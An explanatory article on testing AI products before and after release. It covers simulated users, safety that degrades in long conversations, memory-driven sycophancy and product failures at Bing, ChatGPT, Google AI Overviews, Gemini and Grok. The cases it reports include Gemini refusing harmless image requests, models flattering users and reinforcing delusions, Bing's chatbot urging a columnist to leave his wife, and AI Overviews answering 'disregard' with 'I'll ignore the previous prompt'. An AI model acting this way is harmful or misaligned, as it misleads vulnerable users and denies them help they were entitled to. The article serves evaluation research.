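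GPT-4o and similar language models achieved near-perfect results on medical knowledge tests, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*. But a summary by Nature Asia reports that participants who used such models identified relevant medical conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group.

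The researchers read the conversations in 30 cases and found that participants had often given the model incomplete or incorrect information, and that the model had sometimes replied with misleading or incorrect information. A doctor testing the same model would know which symptoms matter and would probably mention them without being asked. Expert testers can therefore make this failure harder to find, even though they are the best at recognising a wrong diagnosis.

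Bean and colleagues concluded that neither existing benchmarks nor conversations with simulated users had predicted the difficulties that arose with real people. The simulations probably missed these difficulties because a language model playing a patient has a written description of the case and can state the facts clearly. A person with a headache has to decide which facts to mention, then understand the answer and choose what to do.

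The researchers found this failure with ordinary participants in a controlled study, which a developer could also run before release. EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?* reports that the researchers recommend user testing with diverse populations. Such a test should measure what participants understand and decide, as well as what the model writes.

The result may be less severe for models that ask better questions, but OpenAI's researchers found in the MentalHealthBench tests that newer models, although improved, still had difficulty asking for the right context.

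### Where simulated users help

Simulated users can still help researchers study the model's side of a conversation. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, published a test with 157 simulated users who showed signs of suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many of them difficult cases. They held more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model versions from eight developers. Automated graders looked for 14 kinds of behaviour that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

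OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude. Transluce used it to make the simulated users more realistic, and also checked the simulations and the graders against human labels. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in about 69 to 82% of the relevant conversations. Rates for the newest models ranged from 2 to 36%.

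These percentages describe cases that Transluce chose, so they don't measure how often models fail with the public. They are more useful for comparing models, because every model faces the same simulated people, whereas conversations with real users always differ. The simulations also revealed problems that Transluce had not defined at the start. For instance, recent models would help with creative writing about suicide even when details suggested that users were writing about themselves.

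The Oxford result is a reason for caution about a different use of simulation, predicting how people will respond to a model. Realistic simulated messages can show whether a model is likely to encourage a delusion, but they are much weaker evidence of whether a real person would believe the model, call a crisis line or stop taking medication. To test those predictions, researchers have to compare them with what real people did when they used the same model.

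### Who can take part safely

The simplest remedy for many groups is to recruit them as testers. Developers can pay speakers of little-tested languages, older people or people with little technical experience to try an unreleased model on ordinary tasks. Teenagers can take part with their parents' permission if the tasks are harmless, such as homework. Developers should recruit enough people from each group to examine its results separately.

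A developer can't ethically give an untested model to people in a psychotic episode to see whether it worsens their delusions. People in that state may be unable to give informed consent, and the harm could last long after the test. The same objection applies to testing the model on people who are planning suicide, or letting teenagers discuss self-harm with a model that may encourage it. OpenAI set a similar limit for MentalHealthBench, asking 44 adults from 16 countries who had used AI for emotional support to give their views only on conversations that did not involve an acute crisis.

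Developers have to combine several substitutes for testers in acute crisis. Clinicians can write realistic conversations and judge the answers, simulated users can repeat the conversations many times, and people who have recovered from a crisis can point out what the clinicians and simulations got wrong. Together they can show whether a model reinforces a delusion or fails to suggest help. None of them can show how a real person in crisis would change over the following days and weeks, so developers still have to look for harm that develops over that time among people using the released product.

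## Testing long conversations

Harm can also build up within a single conversation that runs for hours. A test of one or two turns (a turn is one user message and the model's answer) can miss this harm for two reasons. A longer conversation gives the model more chances to fail, even if the risk per answer stays the same (exposure). The risk per answer can also rise as the conversation goes on (degradation).

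If each turn carries an independent 0.1% risk of failure, the formula used for rare failures gives about a 0.2% chance of at least one failure in 2 turns and an 18% chance in 200. If the risk changes from turn to turn, testers multiply together each turn's chance of no failure, (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), and subtract the product from one. The table compares a constant risk of 0.1% with a risk that starts at 0.1% and grows by 0.01 percentage points per turn.

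| Turns | Chance of at least one failure, constant risk | Chance of at least one failure, rising risk | Risk at the last turn, if rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.11% |
| 20 | 2% | 4% | 0.29% |
| 50 | 5% | 16% | 0.59% |
| 200 | 18% | 89% | 2.09% |

Tests of two-turn conversations can't show whether long conversations fail more often only because they contain more answers, or also because the answers get worse. The difference is large for a user who continues for 200 turns. If the risk per answer stays constant, a developer can measure it in short tests and calculate the risk over a long conversation. If answers get worse, short tests underestimate that risk, and the developer has to test long conversations directly.

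### Failure rate by turn number

The share of conversations with at least one failure rises with length whether each extra turn is just another chance to fail (exposure) or the model's answers get worse as the conversation goes on (degradation). To tell these apart, testers should plot the share of answers that fail at each turn number. A flat line points to exposure, and a rising line points to degradation.

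In real traffic, the average risk of failure per answer can rise in later turns even if the model doesn't get worse as a conversation continues, because long conversations differ from short ones. Suppose 90% of conversations are routine, end by turn 10 and have a 0.05% risk of failure per answer. The other 10% concern a personal crisis, run to turn 100 and have a 0.5% risk per answer. The average risk is about 0.1% up to turn 10 and 0.5% afterwards, although no conversation became riskier. Comparing early and late answers within the same long conversations removes this error.

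Stopping each conversation at its first failure causes the opposite error. The conversations most prone to failure drop out early, so the plotted failure rate can fall even if the risk in each remaining conversation stays constant.

Users may ask for more dangerous things later in a conversation. To separate the effect of length from the effect of the request, testers can put the same final message after a short conversation and after a long one. If the long conversation is about harmless topics, any difference in the model's response comes from length. If it is about the sensitive topic, the difference also reflects what the user and model have already said.

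### Bing in 2023 and ChatGPT in 2025

In February 2023, Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to early users. In long sessions, the chatbot could become argumentative or emotional. During a conversation of about two hours, it told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or provoke answers in a tone the company had not intended. Within days, the company limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, though it soon began to raise the limits.

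A turn limit reduces both exposure and degradation, so Microsoft could use it without knowing which caused the failures. But it also ends long conversations that are going well.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) states that the company's safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules. OpenAI did not publish failure rates by turn number, so outsiders could not check how large the effect was or how early it began.

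The statement appeared in August 2025, amid public concern about a lawsuit over the death of a teenager, Adam Raine. The lawsuit claims that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with him, six times as often as he did, according to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*. Even if the count is correct, it doesn't measure whether the answers became worse over time, and it could include appropriate mentions, such as advice to call a hotline.

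### What experiments have found

The largest controlled experiment tested ordinary tasks, not safety. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) took 600 instructions from existing tests, for tasks such as writing a short program or solving a maths problem, and split each into pieces. In one condition, the model received the whole instruction at once. In another, a second model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The experiment covered 15 models and six kinds of task, and ran each instruction ten times in each condition, producing more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

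Performance was 39% lower on average when the information arrived in pieces over several messages. Splitting the instructions could have removed or distorted some information, so the researchers also gave the models all the pieces in a single message. Performance was then 95.1% of the original level, which rules out lost information as the main cause. The extra turns can't explain the drop by themselves either, because a conversation ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer, so each additional turn gave it another chance to succeed.

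The models became much less consistent. For the same instruction, Laban and Hayashi compared a model's score in its best 10% of runs with its score in its worst 10%. The gap more than doubled, to about 50 percentage points, while the best-case score fell by only 16%. A developer who runs each conversation once could therefore see a good result and miss how often the same conversation goes badly.

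In a smaller experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were already unreliable when the instruction came in two pieces, and splitting it into as many as eight made little further difference. The main problem was therefore a sudden drop at the second turn, not length itself, whereas OpenAI described a gradual decline. All 15 models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the drop may be smaller in current ones.

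Safety studies from 2026 also found large changes within a few turns. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, reports that the median safety score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third. Models specialised for medicine scored below 4.0 by the third turn.

*TAF-MED* (2026) used 4,000 three-turn conversations in which the user said they intended to treat themselves. The share of unsafe answers was 26.4% on the first turn, 63.0% on the second and 53.1% on the third, and 71.6% of conversations contained at least one unsafe answer. If the risk had stayed at 26.4% and the turns had been independent, about 60% of conversations would have contained one. The number of turns therefore accounts for much of the total, but not all of it.

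A model's first answer was a poor predictor of its later ones. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe answer, 61.4% later produced an unsafe one. One model gave fewer unsafe first answers than GPT-5.4 Mini (25.8% versus 33.8%), but 96.2% of its conversations that began safely later produced an unsafe answer, compared with 70.9% for GPT-5.4 Mini. A single-turn test would have ranked that model as safer, even though it was more likely to become unsafe later in a conversation.

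These figures still don't measure the effect of length alone. Among conversations with a safe first answer, the unsafe rate on the second turn was 79.9% when the user compared themselves with other people, but 21.5% when the user asked about pharmacies or how to get a drug. The unsafe rate also fell between the second and third turns. The user's next message clearly mattered a great deal, perhaps more than the number of turns.

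The conversations that worried OpenAI also ran far longer than three turns. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) followed conversations for up to 101 turns while a user kept pursuing a harmful goal. It measured safety throughout each conversation and found that the share of safe responses declined in models from several developers. The researchers attribute the decline to the user's persistence rather than to the number of turns alone. Their plots for individual models, such as Llama-3.2-3b, use 50 conversations each, so a measured rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. That sample is big enough to show a large decline but too small to detect a rare failure.

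### Possible causes of degradation

One proposed cause is imitation. A language model continues the text in its context, so its earlier answers can serve as examples for the next one, and a single bad answer makes another more likely. Laban and Hayashi provide good evidence for this in ordinary tasks. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on four of the tasks when it received all the pieces in one message. It scored 76.6% when the user revealed the pieces one by one and then restated them all in a final message. The final message held the same information in both cases, so the earlier conversation must have lowered the score. They also found that models relied too heavily on their own earlier, incorrect attempts.

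Another possible cause is that instructions lose influence as the context fills with other text. The evidence is mixed. Laban and Hayashi found that models relied too much on the first and last turns and neglected those in between. That would explain why a model overlooks a fact from the middle of a conversation, but not why it would stop following a system prompt, which comes at the beginning. Having the user repeat all earlier information at every turn recovered about 31% of the lost performance for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o, which suggests that forgetting is at most part of the problem.

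Safety training may also use mostly short conversations, which would give a model little practice at refusing on turn 150. OpenAI's remark about common, short exchanges fits this explanation, but it is an observation, not an experimental result. To test the explanation properly, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same material, changing only the length of the conversations.

Finally, user and model may reinforce each other. A user who receives agreement may make a stronger claim, which the model then has to answer. Microsoft reported something similar in 2023, when Bing's chatbot sometimes reflected the tone of the user's questions. Laban and Hayashi's experiment can't test this, because their simulated user only passed on facts from a fixed list. Testers could compare conversations in which a simulated user reacts to the model with conversations in which the model receives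 similar messages from a recording. If answers deteriorate only when the user reacts, the feedback is responsible.

The remedy depends on the cause. Removing or correcting earlier bad answers would help if the model was imitating them, and repeating the safety instructions would help if they had lost influence. Neither would do much about a user whose beliefs have grown stronger over several hours.

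### What OpenAI has measured since August 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI reported results on a new set of long conversations, based on real situations and chosen because the model was likely to fail. It estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on them, but did not say whether that figure referred to answers or to whole conversations. It also said the updated GPT-5 was safer than before in long conversations about self-harm, and that its safety held up better as the conversations went on.

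OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports a test in which simulated users reacted to the model's answers and tried to get it to break the rules. In conversations about mental health, the share of answers that complied with OpenAI's policy rose from 75.3% for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 98.5% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The share rose from 85.7% to 98.5% for emotional reliance and from 90.4% to 97.7% for self-harm.

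These are shares of answers, not of conversations. If 1.5% of answers fail independently, 26% of conversations with 20 answers contain at least one failure. If all the failures fall in the same few conversations, the share could be as low as 1.5%. OpenAI did not report the share of conversations with a failure or break the results down by turn. The improvement from one model to the next is clear, but it is unclear from these figures whether GPT-5.4 still gets worse as a conversation continues.

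OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) addresses another problem, in which an innocent-looking request becomes dangerous because of something the user said earlier. After an update, safe responses in long test conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI gave no absolute rates. If the 50% figure means that the share of safe responses grew by half, that share was at most 67% before the update. That is low, even for deliberately difficult cases, nine months after OpenAI publicly described the weakness.

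OpenAI has kept the simulated-user tests. It included them in its July 2026 safety report on GPT-5.6, alongside forecasts from deployment simulation, and again when it updated the model in August.

### Three ways to test at length

The cheapest method is a scripted dialogue, in which the tester writes every user message in advance. Testers can repeat a script exactly and use it to compare models. The most common problem is that the next scripted message doesn't fit the model's reply. If the script continues with "thanks, I'll try that" after the model has refused to help, the rest of the conversation makes little sense, and the problem grows with every turn. Scripts therefore work best for short sequences, such as a refusal followed by one more attempt to get the model to help.

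Simulated users avoid this because they can respond to the model. They are also cheap in short conversations. Laban and Hayashi estimate that their experiment cost about $5,000, or roughly 2.5 cents per conversation. They checked several hundred conversations by hand and found errors by the simulated user or the automatic scoring in fewer than 5%, and errors that disadvantaged the tested model in fewer than 2%.

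However, Laban and Hayashi's simulated user only had to reveal a few known facts. Someone who is lonely, confused or manic is much harder to imitate over 200 turns, and a simulated user can be too clear or too cooperative, as the Oxford study of medical advice suggests. An adversarial one pushes harder than most people would. Laban and Hayashi think real conversations would go worse than their simulated ones, because people don't always supply all the necessary information. They also concede that revealing one small piece at a time can seem unrealistic and adversarial.

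The computation needed for a test rises quickly with the length of the conversation, because the model has to process all the earlier turns again each time it answers. Over 200 turns, it processes 1 + 2 + … + 200 = 20,100 turns' worth of text, compared with three for a two-turn conversation. Developers can store and reuse much of this work, but a 200-turn test still requires 200 answers from the model and 200 messages from the simulated user.

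The third method is to restart a long real conversation from a late point, as in deployment simulation, so testing turn 200 takes only one new answer. Suppose the risk doubles from 0.1% at turn 2 to 0.2% at turn 200. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, testers need about 23,500 answers at each of those two turns. With simulated users, they would have to generate 4.7 million answers to get the ones at turn 200. Restarting real conversations takes only 23,500 new answers, provided the developer has that many long conversations and permission to use them.

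Sheahan and Carroll note that about 67% of the WildChat conversations they sampled had two user turns or fewer. Testing on a large random sample from such a collection mostly covers the beginnings of conversations, so testers need to select long conversations deliberately and report those results separately.

Restarting a real conversation with a new model also leaves the old model's answers in the history, so a new model that flatters users more would start with a user who had received less flattery. The test then ends before the user replies. Testers can partly correct both problems by having a simulated user continue the real conversation for ten or twenty turns. The simulation then starts from a real person's history and has less time to drift away from it.

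### Why extra turns did not improve OpenAI's forecasts

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that in preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve its estimates of failure rates after release. If multi-turn effects were strong, simulating them should have improved the estimates.

The same paper contains some further evidence that the effects are moderate on average. OpenAI had GPT-5.4 continue conversations that users had held with GPT-5.4 itself and others they had held with GPT-5.2. Comparing the two sets showed how much it mattered that another model had written the earlier answers. Without the errors caused by an imperfect copy of the product's environment, the largest forecast error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

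But these results are average failure rates across all sampled traffic, which long conversations may barely affect. Suppose 1% of the sampled answers come from very long conversations, and failures are ten times as common there. Those extra failures raise the overall rate by only 9%. OpenAI's forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates, so their other errors would hide an effect of that size, even though it would matter greatly to the people in those conversations.

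The lack of improvement may have other causes. A real prefix may already be long, so a single new answer captures some of the effect of length. The simulated users may also have added as much error as the extra turns removed. OpenAI published no data from the preliminary experiments and did not say how many turns it simulated, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. Many of GPT-5.4's failure rates were also fairly similar to GPT-5.2's, and a model with a very different manner could change its users' behaviour more.

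Emotional reliance, in which the model encourages an unhealthy dependence on itself, could plausibly build up over many turns. OpenAI forecast 10.6 cases per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.4 and later measured 32.1. We would expect such a gap if single-answer tests missed a gradual effect, but it isn't proof, because the paper attributes most of its largest errors to the imperfect copy of the product's environment. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to report forecast errors separately for long conversations, with and without the simulated turns.

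## Testing with memory and personal settings

Memory carries information about a user from one conversation into the next. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions (standing guidance the user has written), stored files and connected apps such as Gmail.

Software around the model adds text about the user to the context, while the model stays the same. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps: the system extracts statements from past conversations, stores them, retrieves those that seem related to a new request, and adds them to the context. Some products skip the retrieval. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that current assistants usually seem to place a fixed list of memories in the system prompt at the start of each conversation.

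When memory is on, two people who type the same words can give the model different inputs. In an example from OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, a user who once said they like Thai food asks what to have for lunch, and ChatGPT may take that preference into account. If a tester asks the same question from an account with no history, the model receives only the question. The test result applies to new users and to people who have turned memory off, but it may not apply to someone who has used the product for a year.

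ChatGPT saves most of its memories without being asked. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of ChatGPT histories donated by 80 people, users had initiated only 4.1% of the memories. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports a similar share, 4.6% of 7,051 memory updates. The system picked out the rest from ordinary conversation. Testers who write a list of facts about an imaginary user will miss what the software would have picked out, so they should run whole conversations through the product's own extraction step.

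### Does memory make models more sycophantic?

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. It gave no figures. Later experiments found large effects in some models and none in others.

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues had 38 students at US colleges use a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's real conversations, and with a short memory profile distilled from those conversations. The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that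 the user had done anything wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic answers, no context | Change with real conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

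The profiles contained less information than the full conversations but had a much larger effect on three of the models. One likely reason is that each profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Unrelated conversations with no details about the student also raised the rate by 5 to 15 points in three models, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the user. Jain and colleagues had to build their own memory profiles because developers don't offer their products' memory features to outside software.

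The same study tested whether models slanted explanations of political topics towards the user's views. Context alone made no significant difference for either model tested. The slant increased only when the model could infer the user's politics, and then by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Testing with a profile that contains no clues to the user's politics would miss this effect.

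Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used far more prompts, 3,298, on 14 models. They avoided a common error by not counting agreement as sycophancy when the user was right. They wrote each prompt for an invented person, and adding a one-paragraph profile of that person raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile made little difference, and a long conversation about science and coding lowered the rate by 1.5 points. The researchers designed each prompt to elicit inappropriate agreement with the person it was written for, so the effect on ordinary messages is probably smaller.

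Some of the harm arises when software condenses a conversation into memories. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked the model a related question in a new conversation. For questions the model had answered correctly without any history, they measured how often it switched to the answer the user's mistake would suggest. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it could read the whole earlier conversation. With three commercial memory systems, the rate was 18 to 41%, although it stayed below 4% on science questions.

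The memory systems often kept the user's claim and dropped the assistant's correction. With Mem0, one of these systems, the moral error rate was 43.7% when the assistant had earlier supported the user and 42.1% when it had objected. The rate fell to 6.9% when the user had accepted the correction. A developer who tests only the model's answers, using accurate profiles written by hand, would miss this fault.

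Some published failure rates are much higher. Pulipaka and colleagues found a median sycophancy rate of about 97% across 18 models. However, they used a search procedure to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and counted a failure if any of three answers was bad. Their result shows that memory can cause sycophancy in almost any model, but it is a poor measure of how often users encounter it.

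These studies make OpenAI's early statement look too reassuring for some models, though none measured the effect in ChatGPT. The effect varies so much between models that a developer can't rely on results from another model, even its own previous one.

### A paired test

Developers can measure the effect of memory by giving the model each prompt twice, once with a memory profile and once without:

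1. Choose prompts for which the right answer doesn't depend on who is asking, such as factual questions or conflicts in which the user is clearly at fault. A request for a recipe is unsuitable, because the answer should change for a vegetarian.
2. Insert the profile exactly as the product would, in the same place and with the same surrounding instructions.
3. Run both versions in new conversations, with the same model and settings.
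4. Have a grader label every answer as sycophantic or not, without telling it which version produced the answer.
5. Count the prompts whose label changed, separately for each direction.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts with and without a user profile. Adding the profile turns 30 acceptable answers sycophantic and 10 sycophantic answers acceptable. The label stays the same for the other 960 prompts, 90 of which get sycophantic answers both times.

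| | Sycophantic with profile | Acceptable with profile |
|---|---|---|
| **Sycophantic without profile** | 90 | 10 |
| **Acceptable without profile** | 30 | 870 |

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 40 prompts whose label changed. If the profile had no effect, each of these labels would be equally likely to change in either direction, like the toss of a fair coin. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 10, in either direction, would then occur about 0.2% of the time. The usual approximation gives a test statistic of (30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10, and chance alone would produce a value at least that high about 0.16% of the time.

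The profile raised the sycophancy rate from 10% to 12% (95% confidence interval for the increase: about 0.8 to 3.2 points). If the developer had used two separate sets of 1,000 prompts and found the same rates, the p-value would have been about 0.15, too high to rule out chance. Pairing helps because it compares each prompt with itself, which keeps differences in prompt difficulty from affecting the comparison.

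Models' answers vary between runs even when nothing is added, so reporting that "40 answers changed" would exaggerate the effect of memory. In the experiment by Bensal and colleagues, even without any history, about 1% of GPT-5.2's correct answers switched to the wrong option in question, presumably through this random variation. Developers can measure the variation by repeating the test without memory.

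Reusing a few profiles causes the same problem as rewording a few scenarios. If all 30 bad changes came from two of 50 profiles, the p-value would be too small, so the developer should compare results profile by profile. The test also needs at least six changed labels, all in the same direction, to reach the usual 5% significance level, so 1,000 ordinary prompts are too few to detect very rare failures.

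A significant result shows that the added text changed the answers, but not which part of the text did. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Google DeepMind in which people who talked to a model with memory were less inclined to take its advice than a control group. This difference appeared after the first session, when the model had nothing to remember. The researchers suggest that the instructions for personalising answers may explain it. A third version of each prompt, with those instructions but an empty profile, would separate the effect of the instructions from that of the profile. A fourth, with someone else's profile, would show whether the details have to fit the user.

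Outside testers can run a version of this test on ChatGPT. Before starting a temporary chat, a user can choose whether it draws on existing memories and custom instructions. Temporary chats don't create or update memories, so one test prompt can't affect the next. The setting turns memories, custom instructions and plugins on or off together. To test memory alone, testers need to remove the custom instructions and plugins from the account first. OpenAI says it may use limited safety-related context in rare, high-risk situations even when personalisation is off, so some context may remain in the "off" condition for prompts about suicide.

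If memory causes harm, the developer also has to test the fix on prompts where memory should help. Pulipaka and colleagues tried giving the model only memories that closely resembled the question. The strictest setting cut sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%.

### Invented profiles and donated histories

Invented profiles are cheap to create and don't expose anyone's private life. Testers can also change one detail at a time, such as by giving two otherwise identical users opposite beliefs about vaccines. But invented users may not resemble real ones. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) drew on 500 personas whose age, education, job status and personality traits were each chosen at random. Random selection is a good way to test whether personal information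 matters at all, but it ignores how traits tend to occur together in real people.

It is also unclear how many profiles a test needs. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), only 5.5% of sycophantic cases were specific to a few profiles, and most occurred with most of the profiles tested. This suggests that a small, varied set would be enough. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' finding that another person's profile had little effect suggests otherwise. Until someone resolves this, testers should include some profiles that bear directly on the prompt and some that don't.

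Donated histories contain the half-finished plans, contradictions and passing remarks that testers rarely think to invent. Donors can obtain their own data, as participants in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* did by using their right of access under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Jain and colleagues instead collected new conversations with consent and let participants delete anything they didn't want to share. Only six did so, removing 14 messages in total, but people who know researchers will see their messages may avoid sensitive subjects.

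Donors can consent to share their own messages, but they can't consent for the partner, patient or colleague they wrote about. Removing names does little to protect someone when a profile combines their job, home town and illness. A developer has far more histories than any outside researcher, but its users' privacy settings restrict what it may do with them. On personal ChatGPT accounts, the setting that lets OpenAI use chats to improve its models also covers remembered information. People with the most sensitive histories are probably the least likely to share them, and some may be the most vulnerable to a model that agrees too readily.

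A sensible compromise is to run most tests on invented profiles and repeat them on a small set of donated ones, kept on secure systems and deleted on an agreed date. If the effect is much larger with the donated profiles, the invented ones are too simple.

### Effects that take months

A paired test can measure how memory changes an answer, but not how months of personalised answers change the person. Akbulut and colleagues studied 992 people who talked with a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Participants felt closer to the model as the days passed, but those whose model remembered earlier sessions felt no closer than the control group. They also accepted no more of the impossible suggestions the researchers had planted in a final task.

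Memory also seemed to have two smaller effects. With memory, the number of personal details people revealed rose faster, and people accepted more of the model's plausible suggestions. Both results came from exploratory analyses that did not correct for multiple comparisons, so they need confirmation.

Five days is also a short time. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) cites earlier research suggesting that studies need at least four weeks to reveal nonlinear patterns. By the fifth session, the model in the DeepMind trial had summaries of only four conversations, whereas a regular user may have hundreds of conversations.

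Over that time, memory could let the user and model keep reinforcing each other from one conversation to the next, because each new answer would start from the stored version of the user's belief. Developers can invent a year of conversations and test how the model responds to the resulting profile, but they can't learn from this what a real person would have confided over the year, or whom they would have stopped asking for advice. When a new memory feature launches, the public has not yet had months to use it. A developer could measure its long-term effects by delaying the feature for a randomly chosen group of consenting users and comparing them with the rest several months later.

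## Testing the whole product as well as the model

Memory is one of several things a company adds between the user and the model. The company's software assembles the context for each message, and in many products it also searches for pages and adds extracts from them, a step called retrieval. Filters may block the request or the answer. The interface controls what appears alongside the answer, such as links or a banner with a crisis line.

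Companies often build several products on one model. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, said in June 2026 that Search and the Gemini assistant run on the same models but differ at the product level, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026). Testing the model alone can't show how either product will behave.

### How working parts fail together

A product can fail even if every part works as intended. Suppose a search engine finds the page that best matches a question, and a model summarises that page accurately. If the page is a joke, the user receives the joke as advice. Testers who scored the search engine on relevance and the model on accurate summaries would pass both.

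Testing every combination of a product's parts quickly becomes impractical. A product with ten parts that can each be on or off has 1,024 possible configurations. If a failure depends on only two parts, six well-chosen configurations are enough to cover every on-off combination of every pair, but those six could still miss a failure that depends on three parts.

### Jokes and commands in Google's AI Overviews

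In May 2024 Google announced that it was bringing AI Overviews, model-written answers shown with its search results, to everyone in the United States. Some gave absurd advice, such as using glue to make cheese stick to pizza.

Google had tested its AI Overviews feature with red teaming, samples of typical queries and a trial on a share of search traffic, according to *AI Overviews*, a statement it published about two weeks after announcing the feature. It reported about the same accuracy as for featured snippets, an older feature that displays key information from a web page. That may well be true for typical queries, since the feature can usually draw on good pages to answer them.

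The failures came mostly from unusual queries. Google said practically nobody had searched for "How many rocks should I eat?" before screenshots of the answer spread. Few serious pages discuss the question, but a geological software company had republished a satirical article about it, and the AI Overview drew on that. Other answers drew on sarcastic forum posts. Google also said many of the circulating screenshots were fake, including some that showed dangerous advice about smoking during pregnancy.

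Testers could have collected a hundred satirical articles and forum jokes, written the question each one appears to answer, and searched for those questions. A list of known satire sites would not have caught the article about rocks, because it was on a serious company's website. The fixes Google described mostly limited which queries get an AI Overview and which pages it can draw on. This suggests the language model was not the main problem.

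Google also said it had found content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an AI Overview. That figure covers harmful or obscene content rather than all errors, and it counts each query once no matter how many people type it.

AI Overviews failed in another way in May 2026. Android Authority's *Google's AI Overviews are so confused* (2026) reports that a search for "disregard" produced the reply "Understood! I'll ignore the previous prompt and start fresh". "Remember", "start" and "forget" caused similar problems, even when the user added the word "definition". Engadget's *Google is currently struggling to define words like disregard, stop and ignore* (2026) describes a search that worked once in a private browsing window and failed the next time, so a tester who tried each word once could have missed the problem.

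Reid said that Google had been extending its definitions to many more words and languages, and that the system had mistaken a word for a command. *Google AI Overviews glitch misreads search queries as commands* (Shrivastava, 2026) suggests that the problem began when Google added its Gemini 3.5 Flash model to Search. Google denied any link to the search upgrades it had just announced. Whatever the cause, Google could have run every word it was adding through the finished product several times before launch. Reid said that medical and financial queries get extra scrutiny before launch. It makes sense to prioritize those, but testing a list of dictionary words as well would take little effort.

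Google said it was working on a fix, but similar failures continued. In June a user reported that AI Overviews seemed to flirt with them after they searched for "you mean a lot to me" (Mehta, 2026, *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal*).

### Gemini's images of people

Gizmodo (2024) reported that in February 2024 Google's Gemini app produced pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and appeared to refuse to create images of white people. Google paused the app's ability to generate images of people about three weeks after launching the feature.

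Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. The tuning didn't account for requests where a range made no sense. Over time, the model had also become much more cautious than Google intended, and it refused some harmless requests.

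Raghavan did not say what tests Google had run before launch, or whether the tuning had changed the image model itself, the instructions the app gave it, or both. Google could have found out which by sending the same requests to the image model directly and through the app.

A small test would probably have revealed the problem. To test a rule such as "show a range of people", developers need some requests where it should apply and some where it shouldn't. They could write 50 ordinary requests, such as for a person walking a dog, and 50 that name an ethnicity or a historical setting. Even if only one in ten of the second group went wrong, testing 29 of them would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Testers could also change only the ethnicity in otherwise identical requests to see whether the app refuses requests for some groups more often.

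Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later promised staff better launch processes and "robust evals and red-teaming" in a memo quoted by Michigan Public (2024).

### Grok in July 2025

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X when users tag it. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

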